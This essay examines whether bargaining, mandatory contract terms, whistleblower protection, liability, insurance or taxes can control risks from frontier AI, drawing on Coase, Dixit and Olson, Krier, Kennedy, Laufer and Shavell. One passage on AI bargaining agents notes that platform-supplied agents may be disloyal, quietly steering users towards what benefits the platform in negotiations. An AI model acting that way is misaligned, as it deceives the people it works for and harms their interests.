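Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, divide the decision into two stages. Each person first decides independently whether to join the negotiations. Those who join then bargain as smoothly as Coase imagined. In the example, 200 million people paying $10 each would raise the $2 billion. One person's money makes no difference if 200 million others join, because the project will stop anyway, or if too few join to reach $2 billion even with her $10. Her decision matters only in the very unlikely case that her $10 completes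 the sum.

The organisers could make every contribution essential by announcing that there will be no deal unless all 300 million people join, but this threat is hard to believe. Each person knows that if she alone stayed out, the others would still gain almost $1 billion by going ahead without her.

Dixit and Olson's model produced outcomes ranging from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs could undermine the efficient one. They outlined a form of coercion as a remedy. People seem to free ride somewhat less than this theory implies. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment based on the same two stages, in which groups fell short of the efficient result, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted.

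Large groups do not always fail, either. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study groups whose members must give something up to take part, and which succeed only if a certain fraction of them do. As the group grows, the chance of success approaches 100% if the required fraction shrinks quickly enough, and zero otherwise. This may be why a campaign for a new law can succeed with a few thousand active members in a country of millions. Buying off the developer in the example requires two-thirds of the people affected to contribute, however many there are, so the group would probably fail.

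People also cannot see how much a risk matters to somebody else. Suppose the harm varies evenly between $2 and $18 per person, instead of being $10 for everyone, and each person knows only her own figure. An organiser who asks people what they would pay to stop the project will get low answers, because a higher answer means a higher bill and, among 300 million people, one answer almost never changes the result. If everyone claims to lose only $2, the organiser raises $600 million.

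A flat fee does no better. A little over half the population would find a $9 fee worthwhile, and even if none of them tried to free ride, they would raise only about $1.5 billion, the most any flat fee could raise. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved more generally that as the group grows, the chance that any voluntary scheme will pay for a worthwhile public good falls towards zero if the cost per head is more than the good is worth to the person who values it least.

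If the people have a veto, they instead have a reason to exaggerate the harm. If all of them claim a harm of $18, the developer must pay $5.4 billion. This would block even the $5 billion project, although its true harm is still $3 billion.

Whether bargaining succeeds can therefore depend on which side holds the right, even when contact is free. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, looked for ways of assigning rights that would lead to efficient deals over public goods. Some were purely voluntary, while others required slightly coercing people to take part. In the example, a compulsory charge of $7 per person would raise $2.1 billion and stop the $2 billion project, but nearly a third of the population would pay more than the harm they avoided. Such a charge would be a tax, and collecting it would require a government.

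Poverty also distorts the bargain. Suppose half of the 300 million people can spare only $1, although the risk is as serious for them as for the others. Even if everyone paid as much as they could, the fund would reach only $1.65 billion and the project would go ahead. A poor person's health counts for less in this negotiation because she has less money to protect it. If she had the right to refuse, she would not need to pay to stop the project, but she might accept a low price for her consent because she needed cash.

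### What people do in bargaining experiments

Laboratory experiments are more encouraging. Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), in *The Coase Theorem*, gave pairs of students a chart of numbered options, each with a payment for each student. A coin flip decided which student was the "controller", with the power to choose an option.

In one version, without a deal, the controller, A, would pick the option that paid A $11 and B nothing. Another option paid A $4 and B $10, for a total of $14, the most the pair could earn. B could offer A, say, $7.50 to choose it. A would end up with $11.50 and B with $2.50, so both would gain. The students talked face to face, and the researchers paid them according to any agreement they signed.

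*Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1986) used the same basic design with groups of up to 20. The results below come from a review by law professor McAdams (1998).

| Who bargained, and what they knew | How often they chose the best joint outcome |
|---|---|
| Pairs who saw all the payments | 23 of 24 |
| Pairs who saw only their own payments | 19 of 20 |
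| Groups of three who saw all the payments | 27 of 29 |
| Groups of three who saw only their own payments, with one controller | 19 of 21 |
| Groups of three who saw only their own payments, with two controllers | 9 of 15 |
| Groups of 3 to 20 in the 1986 study | 93% of 445 decisions |

The bargaining itself seems to have produced these results. In a similar experiment by Harrison and McKee, which McAdams also describes, pairs who could not pay each other never chose the best joint outcome in 12 decisions. When the researchers allowed payments, 15 of 17 pairs chose it.

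Groups of 10 and 20 did even better than the rest, choosing the best outcome 98% of the time, so a larger group does not by itself prevent a deal. But 20 people in a laboratory have advantages that 300 million strangers lack. The researchers had already brought the participants together, so they did not have to decide whether to join, a decision central to Dixit and Olson's argument. A printed chart listed the payments in dollars, and the participants could rely on the researchers to enforce the agreement. McAdams notes that disagreements are common in experiments where people bargain anonymously, even when a deal would clearly benefit everyone.

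Groups with two controllers and private information had the worst result in the table. This version is also the closest to the AI case, where several developers each make decisions that affect the same people, who know much less about the risk than the developers do. The 60% figure is rough, though, because it comes from only 15 groups.

Unclear legal rights may hinder bargaining less than Coase's conditions suggest. Bar-Gill and Engel tested whether people need well-defined property rights to bargain well, and found that such rights had only a limited effect on efficiency. So a law that only declared whether people have a right to be free of AI risk might do little to help them reach a deal, though it could greatly change who pays.

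None of these experiments involved a disaster of unknown size or likelihood. Barrett and Dannenberg came closer in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They asked groups of ten to contribute enough money to avoid a "catastrophe" that would cost every member part of their earnings. Most groups raised the money when they knew how much they needed, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But cooperation collapsed when players knew only a range for the required amount.

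Simple arithmetic explains the collapse. Suppose each of ten people will lose $15 unless the group buys 150 tokens at $1 each. If the group has already bought 149, the last token saves its buyer $15, so somebody will buy it. Now suppose the number needed is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 200. Within that range, one more token lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth $1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the buyer, who must pay $1, so nobody has a financial reason to buy the token.

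Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be, or how weak its safeguards must be, before a catastrophe becomes likely. If people respond to that uncertainty as Barrett and Dannenberg's players did, they will contribute too little to a common safety fund even if they are all afraid.

### Who already bargains with AI companies

Some people who had no previous dealings with AI companies have negotiated successfully with them. Developers trained models on articles, books and music that they had not paid for, and many copyright holders objected. By April 2026, copyright holders had signed about 280 licensing deals with AI companies, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). One deal, between OpenAI and the newspaper owner News Corp, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Other copyright holders, including the *New York Times*, went to court.

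A large publisher has much of what Coase's argument requires. It knows which works it owns, it can afford lawyers, and it has a legal claim that a developer must take seriously, although courts are still deciding its limits. Individual writers and artists are in a weaker position. In the European Union, developers must disclose information about their training data, and copyright owners can opt out of having their work mined for data. But Jurcys and Fenwick report criticism that such measures mostly help large owners enforce their rights.

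Someone who might be harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack next year is in a much weaker position to bargain than even the individual writer. She cannot point to anything the developer has taken from her, and she has no more reason to negotiate than millions of other people.

### Could AI agents bargain for everyone?

AI itself might remove some of these obstacles. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes giving everyone an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

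In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma tells passing delivery trucks that using the street will cost them more. Each truck's agent works out whether to pay the family and their neighbours or take another route, and everybody's agent waives the charge for a woman in labour on her way to hospital. In another example, a factory wants to pollute more, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. Krier thinks an agent can do all this for pennies, where lawyers might charge $10,000.

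This would remove most of the $5 cost of contact in the earlier example. It could also make enforcement cheaper, since Krier suggests software could hold the money until both sides have kept their promises. But the people affected might still free ride, exaggerate or lack money.

To deal with holdouts, Krier suggests voluntary "bargaining clubs". When a property developer wants to put up an ugly building, each neighbour privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. Krier argues that members do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating risks losing the deal and doesn't raise a member's own payment.

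A large group probably cannot bargain with developers if every member keeps a veto. If a project harms each neighbour by between $2 and $18, a common price that satisfies everyone must be at least $18, and the neighbour with the highest demand sets it. If the club accepts an average price of $10 instead, nobody gains much by exaggerating, but half the members receive less than the harm they suffer, and the club has overruled them as a government would. Krier also suggests that people who habitually demand too much should lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they claim. A voluntary club cannot impose either penalty on somebody who refuses to join.

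Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even if the pollution does more harm than the factory's output is worth. He therefore wants governments or charities to provide a basic agent for people who cannot afford one, perhaps through vouchers, and he would settle some community questions by equal votes instead of payments. He would leave existing law and democratic politics to decide whether people start with a right to pollute or a right to clean air. A basic agent would help a poor person negotiate but would not give her more money to offer, so for the most serious risks, the starting rights would matter more to her than the agent.

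Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could make searching, negotiating and enforcing contracts far cheaper, but they are less sure that people would be better off. When AI makes it easy to write job applications, for example, employers receive too many to read, and good candidates become harder to find. Firms whose customers use AI agents may also find new ways to disguise their prices. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect as a question for future evidence.

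Two of the problems they describe would be serious for bargaining over safety. One person could pose as thousands by creating false identities, and if a developer were paying everyone at risk, people would have a strong incentive to invent victims. Reliable proof of identity could prevent this, but almost everyone would need to have it.

The other problem is that agents may be disloyal. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from agents that a platform supplies, which may steer users towards whatever benefits the platform. Many agents run on models from a handful of frontier developers, so someone bargaining with one of these companies over the safety of its next model might depend on an agent built by that company or by a competitor with similar interests. Krier expects customers to abandon disloyal agents for better ones, but they can do so only if they notice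 the disloyalty, which is hard to detect in a negotiation over a small chance of disaster.

Diesel fumes are also much easier to price than a catastrophe. A truck's agent can estimate how much its exhaust will bother people on a street. To price the release of a new AI model, a person's agent would need to know the chance that the model will contribute to a disaster, and published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ enormously. The developer usually knows most about the model and has a reason to make it look safe. Future people cannot instruct an agent.

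Krier thinks the state should prohibit actions that create catastrophic risks and leave agents to settle everyday conflicts over noise, traffic and pollution. Someone who means to release a deadly pathogen will not negotiate over a price, and Krier concedes that agents could do little to stop him. He also says that no market can price a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation.

This concession covers much of what worries people about frontier AI, but its boundary is unclear. A prohibition would presumably apply to a developer that knowingly released a model able to guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. It is harder to say whether it should apply to a developer whose weak safeguards raise the chance of a pandemic by one in 100,000. Unlike the terrorist, this developer would be willing to negotiate. But if the pandemic would kill ten million people, the added risk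 amounts to 100 expected deaths spread across eight billion people, so hardly anyone would have a reason to spend even a few minutes instructing an agent about it.

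## Does unequal bargaining power justify mandatory contract terms?

Unlike outsiders, an AI developer's customers, its employees and the firms that build on its models have a contract with it, but many have little say in the terms. A new safety engineer may have to sign the same confidentiality clause as everyone else. A small company that makes a medical app depends on how well the developer tested the underlying model.

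Lawmakers can respond to unequal bargaining power with compulsory terms, which are contractual duties that the protected party cannot sign away. As Kennedy (1982) explains in *Distributive and Paternalist Motives in Contract and Tort Law*, the law allows the transaction but attaches duties to it, and the parties remain free to walk away or to agree on any price. US examples include required terms in insurance policies and the right to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller. For AI, a compulsory term might require a developer to compensate users for certain losses or to let employees report dangers.

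### Take it or leave it

The traditional case for mandatory terms is that a strong party can dictate a contract to a weak one. Helen Henningsen was injured in 1955 when the steering failed on a new Plymouth her husband had bought less than two weeks earlier. The standard contract limited the maker's duty to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. The big American carmakers all used the same warranty, so the couple could not have found a better one elsewhere. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to enforce the limit, partly because buyers had little bargaining power.

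The argument applies easily to AI. There are only a few frontier developers, and if they all disclaim responsibility for the same losses, being able to choose among them will not help a customer.

Many economists doubt that weak bargaining power explains missing safety. Suppose only one company sells an AI assistant, which costs $20 a year per user to run. There are 1,000 potential customers, and the most each would pay per year is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The company earns the most by charging $60, at which price 400 people subscribe and it makes a profit of $16,000. The customers' weak position costs them a lot, because competition would have pushed the price down to about $20.

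Suppose a safeguard would cost $10 per user, and every customer values it at $15. If the company adds it, the most profitable price rises to $72.50, 425 people subscribe, and profit grows to about $18,060, so the company offers the safeguard even if no law requires it. If customers valued it at only $6, adding it would cut profit to $14,440, and the company would leave it out. A seller in a competitive market would also leave it out, since nobody would pay the $10 it costs.

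Kennedy makes the same point about landlords. Some tenants pay high rents and get excellent service, so landlords are evidently willing to sell good conditions. A profit-seeking landlord would make repairs if poorer tenants would pay what they cost. A similar argument applies to jobs, where an employer could offer safer conditions instead of higher pay. Bargaining power would then affect wages more than safety.

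This reasoning can fail even when everyone is well informed. A company that sells one version at one price has a reason to please the customers who are closest to leaving. If those customers care little about safety, the company may omit a safeguard that its loyal customers would pay for. The reasoning also assumes that the company knows what buyers value and that buyers know what they are getting, which is often untrue of AI.

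### Who pays for a compulsory term?

Buyers can gain from compulsory terms even if sellers raise their prices, as opponents often say they will. If competing sellers pass on the whole cost of a $10 safeguard, a buyer who values it at $15 gains $5, and a buyer who values it at $6 loses $4 or stops buying.

Craswell (1991) argued in *Passing on the Costs of Legal Rules* that the share of a rule's cost that sellers pass on to buyers does not determine whether buyers gain from the rule. The rows below illustrate this with the AI assistant, assuming that all customers value the $10 safeguard equally.

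| Seller | Value of the safeguard to each customer | Price increase | Effect on a customer who keeps buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | $15 | $10 | gains $5 |
| Competing companies | $6 | $10 | loses $4 |
| One powerful company | $15 | $12.50 | gains $2.50 |
| One powerful company | $6 | $8 | loses $2 |

When the powerful company must add the $6 safeguard, it absorbs $2 of the cost, but its customers still lose. With the $15 safeguard, customers gain even though the company raises the price by more than the safeguard costs. The price can rise that far only because the safeguard makes the product worth more to them.

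However, if customers understood the $15 safeguard, sellers would already be offering it, and a law requiring it would mostly affect people who had chosen to do without it.

Even so, some buyers can gain at the sellers' expense. Kennedy takes his main example from Bruce Ackerman's work on housing codes. Suppose a town has 100 flats, and 80 of the tenants would pay far more than the current rent of $700. The other 20 tenants don't care about repairs and would move in with relatives if the rent went up at all. The law then requires repairs that cost landlords $40 a month per flat and are worth $30 a month to each of the 80 tenants. No landlord can charge more without losing tenants to a competitor, so the rent stays at $700. The 80 tenants together gain $2,400 a month, and the landlords lose $4,000.

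A cash payment would help the tenants more cheaply, but the lawmaker in Kennedy's article has no power to tax. The example also works only if landlords cannot easily withdraw their flats. An AI company might similarly have to absorb costs if many of its subscribers would switch to a free chatbot over a small price increase. Kennedy concludes more generally that nobody can predict who will pay without studying the particular market.

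Compulsory terms can also move money between customers. Kennedy (1998), in *The Ex Post Distributive Case for "Insurance-Like" Compulsory Terms in Consumer Contracts*, compares some such terms to compulsory insurance. Suppose a law makes AI companies refund purchases that an AI agent makes without permission. The refunds cost the company $4 a year for a user who rarely lets the agent spend money and $16 for one who often does. If there are equal numbers of each and everyone pays $10 more a year, each light user subsidises a heavy user by $6. Whether this is fair depends on who the light and heavy users are. If the heavy users are mostly prosperous businesses, the law moves money to them from people who have less.

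### Redistribution and paternalism

If weak bargaining power does not explain why safety terms are missing, lawmakers must have other reasons for requiring them. Kennedy finds good efficiency arguments for some compulsory terms, but he thinks two less respectable motives explain many of the rest. Lawmakers want to benefit one group at another's expense (a distributive motive) or to protect people from their own choices (a paternalist motive).

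He thinks that redistribution and paternalism can both be legitimate motives, and that people talk about bargaining power or efficiency instead because those subjects cause less offence. Open redistribution looks like taking sides between social groups, and paternalism reminds people of a time when upper-class men claimed to know what was best for everyone else.

The distributive motive fits one meaning of "weak bargaining power" well. A customer may go without a safeguard because she is too poor to make the company provide it. But a compulsory term does not give her any money. If it raises the price by $10, she must give up something else or go without the product.

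Paternalism raises harder questions. Suppose a lonely man wants a companion chatbot that never interrupts a conversation about suicide to suggest a helpline. He understands the choice, and the company would sell him either version. More bargaining power would not have got him the safeguard, because he does not want it, and a law that requires it overrides his choice. Kennedy rejects the usual view that such a law is justified only if the person is incapable of deciding. He bases paternalism on empathy and thinks a lawmaker may act on a well-founded belief that someone is making a bad mistake.

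That leaves a lot to lawmakers' judgment of people they have never met. The case for overriding a choice seems strong when a person makes it in a crisis and the harm would be permanent. It is much weaker for a programmer who turns off a coding assistant's warnings because they slow her down, if she alone bears the risk.

### When buyers cannot judge safety

A better argument for mandatory terms is based on what customers don't know. In "The Market for 'Lemons'", Akerlof (1970) showed how differences in quality that buyers can't see can drive good products out of a market. His main example was used cars, but the reasoning also applies to AI.

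Suppose half the AI tools on sale are safe. A safe tool costs $80 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs $30 and is worth $40. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average value, $70. Companies that make safe tools lose money at that price and leave the market. Buyers eventually realise that only unsafe tools remain and pay no more than $40. Everyone would have preferred a safe tool at $90.

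A company that advertises its better safety may frighten customers who had not known about the danger, as the legal scholar Richard Posner observed in a 1973 passage that Kennedy quotes. For example, a developer that boasts that its chatbot rarely encourages self-harm also tells parents that chatbots sometimes do. The developer might win some customers from rivals but lead others to avoid chatbots entirely.

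Contract terms are a kind of hidden quality too, because hardly anyone reads them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in "Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?", tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Kennedy points out that even well-educated customers may sensibly decide that studying a long contract is a waste of time when they can't change it and would struggle to enforce it.

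He describes how more competition can then make the terms worse. Suppose every AI company promises to refund unauthorised purchases, which costs the company $10 per user and is worth $15 to each user. One company quietly drops the promise, and no customers leave because none of them had read it. That company can undercut its competitors, who must drop the promise too or lose business. Competition lowers the price by $10, and customers are pleased with the saving, although each is $5 worse off.

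According to Whitford (1995), in *Contract Law and the Control of Standardised Terms in Consumer Contracts*, American legal scholars largely agree that accepting a standard form does not by itself justify enforcing its terms. Courts normally enforce agreements partly because the parties know their own circumstances best. That reason is weak if one party has never seen the clause.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether customers' ignorance is the problem. The company that dropped the refunds may reply that its customers never wanted them, and that its rivals support a law because they cannot match its prices. Kennedy remarks that nobody seems to have the data needed to settle such disputes. A compulsory term also prevents well-informed buyers from choosing a cheaper product without it.

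Lawmakers might therefore try independent testing and clear safety labels before mandating contract terms. Labels could work for risks that a customer bears and can understand, such as losing money to a faulty AI agent. They would do less for safeguards that protect strangers, because those safeguards are a public good.

### Employees who see a danger

Employees often know more about a model's risks than customers or regulators do, but they can lose their jobs for warning others. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company by threatening to take back equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning its existence. After the report, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also released most former employees from the promise.

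The economic objection seems to apply here too. AI engineers are highly paid and have other job offers, so those who want the freedom to speak could ask for it. But Kennedy cites an argument that workers undervalue job security when they are hired, because they prefer not to think about being fired and know little about how the company treats its staff. Someone who joins an AI company may likewise not expect to find a danger that her managers want to keep quiet. By the time she does, she may have years of unpaid equity at stake, which gives the company much more leverage than it had when it was recruiting her.

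Even an engineer with strong bargaining power might sell her silence. Suppose the freedom to warn the authorities is worth $5,000 to her, while her employer would pay $50,000 to avoid the risk of an embarrassing report. Both can gain if the employer pays her to say nothing. If her report would have prevented $10 million of harm to other people, the deal is bad for society, but those people had no part in it. Legal protection for whistleblowers therefore has to be compulsory, because companies would pay employees to waive it if they could.

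Protection that covers only reports of lawbreaking would miss many of the risks that worry AI researchers. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated, so a company could create them without breaking the law.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes further by barring frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not have to show that the company broke the law. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents,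 so a programmer without those duties who found the same danger would have to rely on more general laws.

Such a rule probably costs a careful company little. Kennedy gives the example of an employer that becomes liable when supervisors fire workers for refusing sexual advances. The employer is unlikely to cut wages to cover the cost, because it can order the supervisors to stop. Whistleblower protection can cause false alarms and leaks of trade secrets, but sending reports to a government office instead of the press reduces the leaks. The larger limitation is that a warning helps only if someone has the power to act on it.

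### Firms that build on someone else's model

A rule that protects one firm's customers can also change how that firm's supplier behaves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for one market, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer does its safety work first, the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue.

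In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and each of two firms pays the square of the amount it contributes. Revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers pay more for a safer product. If the firms split revenue equally, each adds safety until the next small amount would cost more than half the revenue it brings in. Each firm contributes 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.50.

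Now suppose the law bars the specialist from selling a product with a safety level below 0.38. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the developer stop contributing, because the specialist will then have to reach 0.38 alone or leave the market. By stopping, the developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.06 in revenue. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it complies, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

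The table applies the researchers' formulas to several rules, with revenue split equally throughout.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
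| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A rule on the specialist alone can lower safety only if it requires less than the firms would have achieved anyway. A stricter rule raises safety, but the specialist bears most of the cost, and at 0.60 it makes no profit.

Rules that bind both firms can work much better. Under the standards in the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more. Without a rule, each firm holds back because it pays the full cost of its own safety work and gets only half the revenue. Each would do more if it could be sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance.

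Bargaining between the firms does not always solve this problem. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms choose the revenue split after learning what the rule requires. With a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, the split that maximises their joint profit gives the developer about 88% of the revenue, and safety still ends at 0.49. Other standard bargaining models also produced cases where a weak rule lowered safety.

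In the model, though, the firms can bargain only over revenue. If they could sign an enforceable contract that set each firm's safety work, they could reach 1.00 without a law. Real contracts can include promises about testing and documentation, but a small app maker may find it hard to check how a frontier developer trained its AI model.

The harmful effect also depends on the specialist being able to make up for whatever the developer leaves out. The specialist may be able to do this by adding filters that block dangerous answers, but is less likely to be able to fix flaws that arise in training. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer says a downstream company cannot easily identify such flaws. A developer that neglects a flaw will also lose revenue if the flaw makes the product unsellable.

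Laufer and colleagues mostly analyze one developer and one specialist, and they leave competition for later research. If a rule covers only a few of the hundreds of products a developer supplies, the developer might hesitate to cut its safety work in response. Laufer and colleagues also caution that their model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

In the model, a weak rule can lower safety only if customers already reward safety, as they might with a medical app that hospitals test carefully before buying. If customers cannot recognise safety and will not pay for it, neither firm would contribute any without a law, so even a weak rule on the specialist could not make the product less safe.

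## Could liability, insurance or taxes replace safety rules?

A government can make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own precautions. Liability does this after an accident, when victims sue, while a tax does it in advance. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have good reason to prevent it, and lawmakers would not need to know which safeguards work.

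Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that decide whether lawsuits or rules control a risk better:

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand their own risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because each company can fit its precautions to its circumstances.
- **Ability to pay.** A company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for.
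- **The chance of a lawsuit.** If victims often fail to sue, the company expects to pay for only part of the harm.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only after an accident, but a regulator must also check companies that never hurt anyone.

Liability suits accidents like a tree falling on a neighbour's garage. The tree's owner knows more about it than any official could, can probably pay for the damage, and cannot hide who was responsible. Liability suits nuclear accidents and dam collapses less well, because they can do far more damage than the operator could pay for. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives these examples and compares liability with regulation mathematically.

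### Shavell's model

Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. Let h be the harm an accident would do. Society wants each firm to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

A firm that is liable for accidents minimises its own costs instead:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that the victim sues after an accident, y is the value of the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue (q = 1) and the firm can pay in full (y is at least h), the two formulas are identical, and a firm that cares only about money takes the ideal amount of care. If either condition fails, such a firm takes too little care.

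In the model, a regulator can force firms to take care regardless of their assets. But it doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets a single standard for all of them.

Suppose a firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x) = 1/(1 + x), with all amounts in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing is certain to have an accident, and spending $4 million cuts the chance to one in five. An accident would cause $25 million of harm at half the firms and $175 million at the other half. The ideal level of care for a firm that would cause harm h is √h − 1, which is $4 million for a low-harm firm and $12.2 million for a high-harm one. A regulator who cannot tell them apart does best by setting the standard at $9 million, the ideal level for the average harm of $100 million.

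| Arrangement | Care by low-harm firm | Care by high-harm firm | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 4 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Uniform standard of 9 | 9 | 9 | 19.0 |
| Liability, assets of 25, every victim sues | 4 | 4 | 24.0 |
| Liability, assets of 175, every victim sues | 4 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Liability, assets of 175, half of victims sue | 2.5 | 8.4 | 18.3 |
| The same liability plus a standard of 4 | 4 | 8.4 | 18.0 |

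If the high-harm firm has assets of $25 million, it ignores the other $150 million of harm it could do, and liability performs worse than the crude standard. If it has $175 million, liability reaches the ideal and beats the standard. When every victim sues, liability starts to beat the standard at assets of about $63 million. For firms that can pay in full, liability is better as long as victims sue at least 42% of the time.

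The last two rows show why a government may want both liability and a safety standard. When only half the victims sue, liability alone leaves both firms taking too little care. Adding a standard of $4 million brings the low-harm firm up to its ideal level, while the threat of lawsuits still makes the high-harm firm spend $8.4 million. The best standard is less than half as strict as it would be without liability, because lawsuits already push the high-harm firm beyond it. If a firm has only $25 million in assets, however, liability never pushes it beyond the best standard of $9 million, so liability adds nothing to the rule.

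Shavell found the same pattern in general. Liability alone is best if firms expect to pay for all the harm they do, rules alone are as good as any alternative if firms expect to pay for very little of it, and combining the two is best in between. He also considered a regulator that knows something about the danger that firms do not. If firms underestimate the risk, they take even less care under liability than their limited assets would suggest, and a standard can correct for the mistake.

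### Should obeying the rules protect a company from lawsuits?

A government that uses both safety rules and liability must decide whether a developer that followed the rules can still be sued. In Shavell's model it should be liable, because the threat of lawsuits makes the riskier firms do more than the rules require.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue for some protection from liability. They point out that many regulated companies are large and can pay damages, so inability to pay cannot be the only reason for regulation. Another reason, they argue, is that courts make mistakes, and companies that fear an undeserved judgment may keep useful products off the market.

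Suppose a medical AI tool would earn its maker $10 million and give patients another $100 million of benefits. Even with proper care, it has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, an expected harm of $50 million. The tool is worth having because its total benefits exceed its expected harm by $60 million. But if courts wrongly blame careful companies in 30% of such cases, the maker expects to pay $15 million in damages, more than it would earn, so it abandons the tool. If a regulator approved the design in advance, the law could shield the maker from claims that it should have done more to prevent harm.

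The liability shield also protects dangerous products that the regulator approves by mistake. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, full immunity is best if society would benefit even from those products. Otherwise, the law should reduce damages, not abolish them. Full immunity is therefore hard to defend for a frontier model that might help cause a catastrophe, but easier to defend for an AI tool that reads X-rays.

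### What developers know and what they would rather not know

AI developers know more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason to rely on liability. But liability may discourage them from learning more. If a company tests a model for a dangerous ability and finds it, the test results can help a victim prove the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects this to deter developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, at a time when society relies heavily on them to do both. He calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers look for the dangers.

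Shavell's model makes its strongest case for liability by assuming that each firm already knows how much harm it could do. An AI developer has to find out, which weakens that case. A rule that requires testing would help by making developers investigate. A regulator would also have only a handful of frontier developers to supervise, so the administrative costs might be modest compared with the sums at stake.

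### Could developers pay?

A company is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full for harm it is legally liable for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of damage and treats the accident as a loss of $30,000. Such people take too little care. They may also take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay for the consequences. For example, a company with assets of only $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

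A company may spend more on care under negligence than under strict liability. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less than proper care. In the earlier example, a high-harm firm with assets of $44 million would spend only $5.6 million on care under strict liability. Under negligence it would spend the full $12.2 million that proper care requires, because that is slightly less than the $12.3 million it would otherwise expect to spend on care and damages together.

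But to enforce this, a court must work out what proper care would have been for that particular firm. Ramakrishnan still considers negligence the best basis for lawsuits over general-purpose models, partly because it takes account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. To help victims, he would let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model had behaved much as a human criminal would.

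Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether frontier AI developers could pay damages of about $20 billion, roughly the most cover any single company can buy from commercial insurers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, found it extremely unlikely that this would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but found that it could well bankrupt many of the start-ups. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they might have to raise the money from investors straight after a disaster.

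These judgments used figures from the first half of 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. By March 2026 its valuation was $852 billion, according to the September Reuters report *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Both companies could probably survive a $20 billion court judgment now, although a valuation is not cash and might collapse after a serious accident.

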